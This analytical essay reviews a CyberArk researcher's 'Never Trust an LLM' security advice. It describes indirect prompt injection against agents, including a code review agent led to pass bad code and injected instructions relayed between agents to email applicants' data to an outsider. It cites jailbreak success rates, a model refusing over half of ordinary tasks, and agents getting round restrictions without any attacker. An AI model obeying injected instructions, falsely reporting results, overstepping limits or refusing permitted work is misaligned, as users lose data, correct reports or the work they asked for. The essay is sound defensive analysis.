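For the same reason, least privilege is hard to apply here. A company could run a separate commit agent for each repository, but it would lose some of the convenience of a single system. Limiting the LLM's decisions looks more practical. Ordinary code could record which repository the changed file came from and allow fixes only there, so the LLM's output couldn't redirect them. Reiner's 2024 guideline about acting as the end user, which he did not repeat in 2025, would also help if the system worked with the permissions of whoever had made the change.

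The attack he described ends with a pull request. If the company merges pull requests automatically, the attacker's change goes into the product. If a person has to approve each one, the attacker still has to get the change past that person.

Reiner did not report which model the agents used, how many attempts he needed, or the success rate of any of the six attacks. His examples show that the attacks are possible in a system built this way, but not how often they would work or how much each defence would reduce them.

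### Guardrails, testing and FuzzyAI

In 2024, Reiner warned developers not to rely on the model's training or system prompt for security, and his six guidelines that year did not include guardrails. In 2025 he recommended guardrails against every attack that works through the LLM. His main principle, however, was "Never Trust an LLM", and he still wanted developers to build security around the models and not within them. He wrote that there was "no silver bullet" and proposed several layers of protection, so that one layer might stop an attack that had passed another.

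CyberArk Labs built its attack generator, FuzzyAI, for this kind of adversarial testing. Eran Shimony said in *AI Gone Rogue* (2025), a CyberArk podcast episode, that he and his colleagues started the project at the beginning of 2024 with some funding from the Israel Innovation Authority, a government agency. The company made it open source on 11 December 2024.

No available source credits Reiner with FuzzyAI. In its announcement, CyberArk (2024) named only the lab as the developer. Shimony named Shai Dvash, Mark Cherp and a third researcher, whose name appears in the podcast transcript as Erez Ashkenazi. The transcript misspells Cherp's surname, so the third researcher may be Nil Ashkenazi, who co-presented with Reiner on AI agents.

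## How far the evidence supports his case

A developer can check what an LLM can reach by listing its tools. Reiner's other premise, that attackers will always be able to manipulate the LLM, depends on how models behave, and they have changed a great deal since he made the claim in 2024. Informed people also disagree about where to put the protection, how common flaws like the one in LoLLMs are, and whether his rule helps when a model misbehaves without an attacker.

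### Will models always be open to manipulation?

In *AI Treason*, Reiner limited his claim to "the current state of LLMs". The jailbreak study he relied on describes models that are now old. The main danger for agents is indirect prompt injection.

More recent attack success rates are often much lower. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested groups of agents on office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with hostile instructions planted in the data the agents read. Each model faced 949 attacked tasks. With no added protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, only 1.5% against the newer Claude Fable 5, and never against GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic had reported that its Mythos 5 model achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Anyone who expects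 better training to solve the problem can point to this trend.

The low figures may not hold outside the tests that produced them. Peters-Gill and his co-authors warned that GPT-5.5's perfect score might reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark, since attackers who adapt their methods have had some success against every leading model. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks, so it may be less cautious elsewhere. Cui, Wu and Backes (2026), in *Rethinking Assessments of Prompt Injection Attacks*, found that real applications were more vulnerable than the ones researchers usually test.

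Attackers can also improve their odds by trying repeatedly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got past Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would succeed about 99% of the time, so some targets seem to resist even a persistent attacker.

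The setting matters as much as persistence. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, technical director David C argued that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated". In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into something like a search box. Developers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. An LLM has no such separation, because it receives everything as one run of text and predicts the next token. He advised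 developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection, and said an LLM may be the wrong choice for uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

David C based his argument on how current LLMs work, so a different kind of model could overturn it. The best evidence against Reiner would be a model that separates instructions from data and resists attackers for years while they are free to change their methods. Reiner's advice would hold even if manipulation did not always work, because it depends only on developers being unable to rule manipulation out, and no result so far lets them do that.

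### Protection inside the model or around it

One approach is to make the model harder to fool by training it to give less weight to instructions found in data, marking outside text as untrusted, or adding guardrails that remove suspicious instructions. These methods are fairly easy to add to an existing product and leave the agent free to change its plans as it works. But they depend on a model or filter recognising an attack, and David C pointed out that attackers can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

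The other approach accepts that the model may be fooled and limits what happens next. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. It divides the work among three parts:

1. A privileged LLM reads the user's request but none of the outside data. It writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. A quarantined LLM reads the outside data and extracts or summarises what the program needs. It has no tools.
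3. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the security rules before using a tool.

If a user asks for a summary of meeting notes to be sent to a colleague, hostile text in the notes could spoil the summary, but it could not add a second recipient, because the privileged LLM wrote the steps without seeing the notes. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier wrote that CaMeL "seems like an important advance". The article he quoted said that CaMeL treats language models as "fundamentally untrusted components", which is close to Reiner's rule.

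Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) described it as stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of single agents, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger reduction when several agents worked together. They measured it on 112 professional tasks from a separate benchmark, AssetOpsBench, and also tested multi-CaMeL, their own extension for groups of agents.

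| Protection | Attacks that succeeded, average of five models | Fall in tasks completed, five models | Fall in tasks completed, two strongest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9% | – | – |
| CaMeL on each agent | 0.2% | 21.6 percentage points | 13.4 points |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% | 24.8 points | about 14.3 points |

Much of the disadvantage comes from planning in advance. The privileged LLM has to write its program before it receives any data, so it needs information about what each tool will return, and it cannot revise the plan when something unexpected turns up.

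As models improve, CaMeL reduces task completion by less, but its measured benefit also shrinks. It could not lower GPT-5.5's attack rate in this test because the rate was already zero. A developer who added CaMeL to such a model would give up some completed tasks in exchange for protection against attacks that the benchmark does not contain. That may be worth it for an agent that makes payments, but probably isn't for one that only tracks parcels.

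The study also supports a warning Reiner gave in 2025, that one manipulated agent can pass an attacker's instructions to the next. The researchers gave CaMeL to each of three agents and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as untrusted data. The third received it as part of its orders and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels.

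Reiner wants developers to build security around models, yet he listed guardrails against all six of his LLM-based attacks. The two positions are consistent if the guardrails are an extra layer. A guardrail can sit outside the main model, and he paired it with at least one other defence each time. His advice would contradict his 2024 guidelines only if a developer relied on an LLM-based guardrail as the security boundary. David C similarly put fixed limits on the system's actions first and techniques that make injection harder second.

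Reiner's list has a weak spot, though. In one of his attacks, the code review agent reports that bad code has no problems. He recommended limiting the LLM's decisions, but judging the code is the agent's whole job. CaMeL would not solve this either, because the quarantined LLM could still return a false verdict. The company would have to rely on guardrails, a second check or a human reviewer. *TaintP2X*, a study by He, Wang and colleagues presented in April 2026, warned that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions.

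A fair comparison would test both approaches with the same model, tasks and adaptive attackers, and measure both damage and tasks completed. The October study comes close, but it used a fixed set of attacks.

### How common flaws like the one in LoLLMs are

Reiner wrote in 2024 that 31% of "the targeted code bases" had remote code execution flaws caused by LLMs. He took the figure from *LLM4Shell* (Liu and Li, 2024), a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports the full study behind the figure. Tong Liu, the study's first author, also found the Vanna AI flaw that Reiner used as his example, so the statistic and the example are not independent evidence.

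The researchers built a tool called LLMSmith and used it in three stages. They first examined 11 frameworks (packages of ready-made code for building LLM applications). They worked backwards from functions that run code and looked for a route from a user's input. They reported 20 vulnerabilities, including one in a calculator tool that ran code without checking it, much as LoLLMs did.

They then searched for public web applications that these flaws might affect. They chose 24 whose source code used the vulnerable functions. They found another 27 without access to the code, mainly by searching app markets for related keywords. They attacked all 51, first asking each one for calculations that an LLM could not do unaided, to make sure that it was running code and not inventing an answer.

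The researchers could run code of their choice in 16 of the 51 applications (31%) and take control of the server in 14 of those. Seven of the 16 required no special effort to get past the model's restrictions or a sandbox.

The 31% is therefore the success rate among applications that the researchers picked because they looked vulnerable. It is not an estimate of the share of all LLM software with such a flaw, though Reiner's wording could easily give that impression. The selection made a large difference. Including one case of SQL injection, attacks worked on 14 of the 24 applications with available code but only three of the other 27. Being able to read the code also made the first group easier to attack. A smaller bias lowered the rate, because 13 of the 51 applications failed only because they were not working properly. Without them the share would be 42%.

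In a much wider search, he and his colleagues scanned 4,772 popular open-source projects that used an LLM and contained functions an attacker might misuse. Their tool flagged 101 suspicious routes from an LLM's output to such a function, in 75 projects (1.6%). They sent 40 reports to developers, who confirmed seven. The tool missed eight of 35 known flaws and raised false alarms. Still, the result suggests that 31% is far too high for LLM software in general.

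The share is much higher among programs designed to run commands. *Takedown* (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents and achieved command execution in five of them without the user's approval. *AgentLens* (November 2026) lists flaws in the coding agents Aider and Roo Code that attackers could reach through a project's instructions or comments. Reiner had described the same route into his imaginary code review system. These results fit his view that the danger depends on what an LLM can reach, and they support it better than the 31% figure does.

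There is also good evidence that the flaws in LLM systems are mostly of known types. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, studied 295 security advisories that mentioned LLM-related components and found no new type of coding error. The most common was code injection, the type of error in the LoLLMs calculator. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, likewise concluded that the LLM usually carries an attack to an existing weakness. But when they tested seven models against the same faulty application, they found large differences in how often the attacks worked. Reiner was right to look for the flaw in the surrounding software, but the choice of model affects how easily an attacker can exploit it.

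Collections of known flaws in LLM applications keep growing. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembled 116 flaws. These collections can't be used to work out how common such flaws are, because nobody knows how many applications are free of them. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to attack a random sample of LLM applications in use, with their owners' permission.

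### When there is no attacker

Reiner based his whole argument on attacks by outsiders. He did not claim that his rule covers models that exceed their instructions on their own, so applying it to them extends his work.

An agent asked to repair a program might get around a restriction that blocks the repair. This could do as much damage as an attack, even though nobody has attacked the agent.

The extension is attractive because removing access works regardless of why the model behaves as it does. An agent without permission to delete records cannot delete them, whether it is acting for an attacker or making a misguided attempt to finish a job. Developers would also need restrictions that hold when an agent looks for a way around them, which "assume breach" already requires.

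Other parts of the advice apply less well. A guardrail that looks for hostile instructions doesn't help when there are none. Giving an agent only its user's permissions does little to protect that user from the agent's own mistakes. CaMeL has a similar gap, because it relies on the privileged LLM to turn the request into a plan. If that plan goes too far, only a security rule against the particular step will stop it. Reiner's "LLM == attacker" is stricter, since a developer who followed it would not trust the planner either.

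Incident reports could show how well the principle of least privilege carries over to language models. If companies published what access a model had used in each incident and whether its task required that access, outsiders could count the incidents that least privilege would have prevented.

### CyberArk's interest in the advice

CyberArk sells the kind of privilege controls that Reiner recommends, and it links AI risks to them. Its *Why reducing AI risk starts with treating agents as identities* recommends "proactive identity management" and warns that attackers can do widespread damage through a single identity with too many privileges.

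Researchers with no such products to sell give much the same advice. The academics Liu and Li recommended least privilege and isolated environments for running code in their 2024 talk, before Reiner published *AI Treason*. David C, writing for a government body, advised developers to constrain the system's actions through safeguards that do not depend on an LLM.

David C also passed on a more precise rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have only the access the stranger should have. This rule closes the gap that indirect prompt injection leaves in Reiner's guideline about acting as the end user. In his code review example, an agent that had read the attacker's documentation file could no longer change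 the product's code.

The independent sources support limiting access, which a company can often do with ordinary code and its existing permission settings. They do not endorse any particular product, and David C told buyers to beware of any said to "stop" prompt injection.
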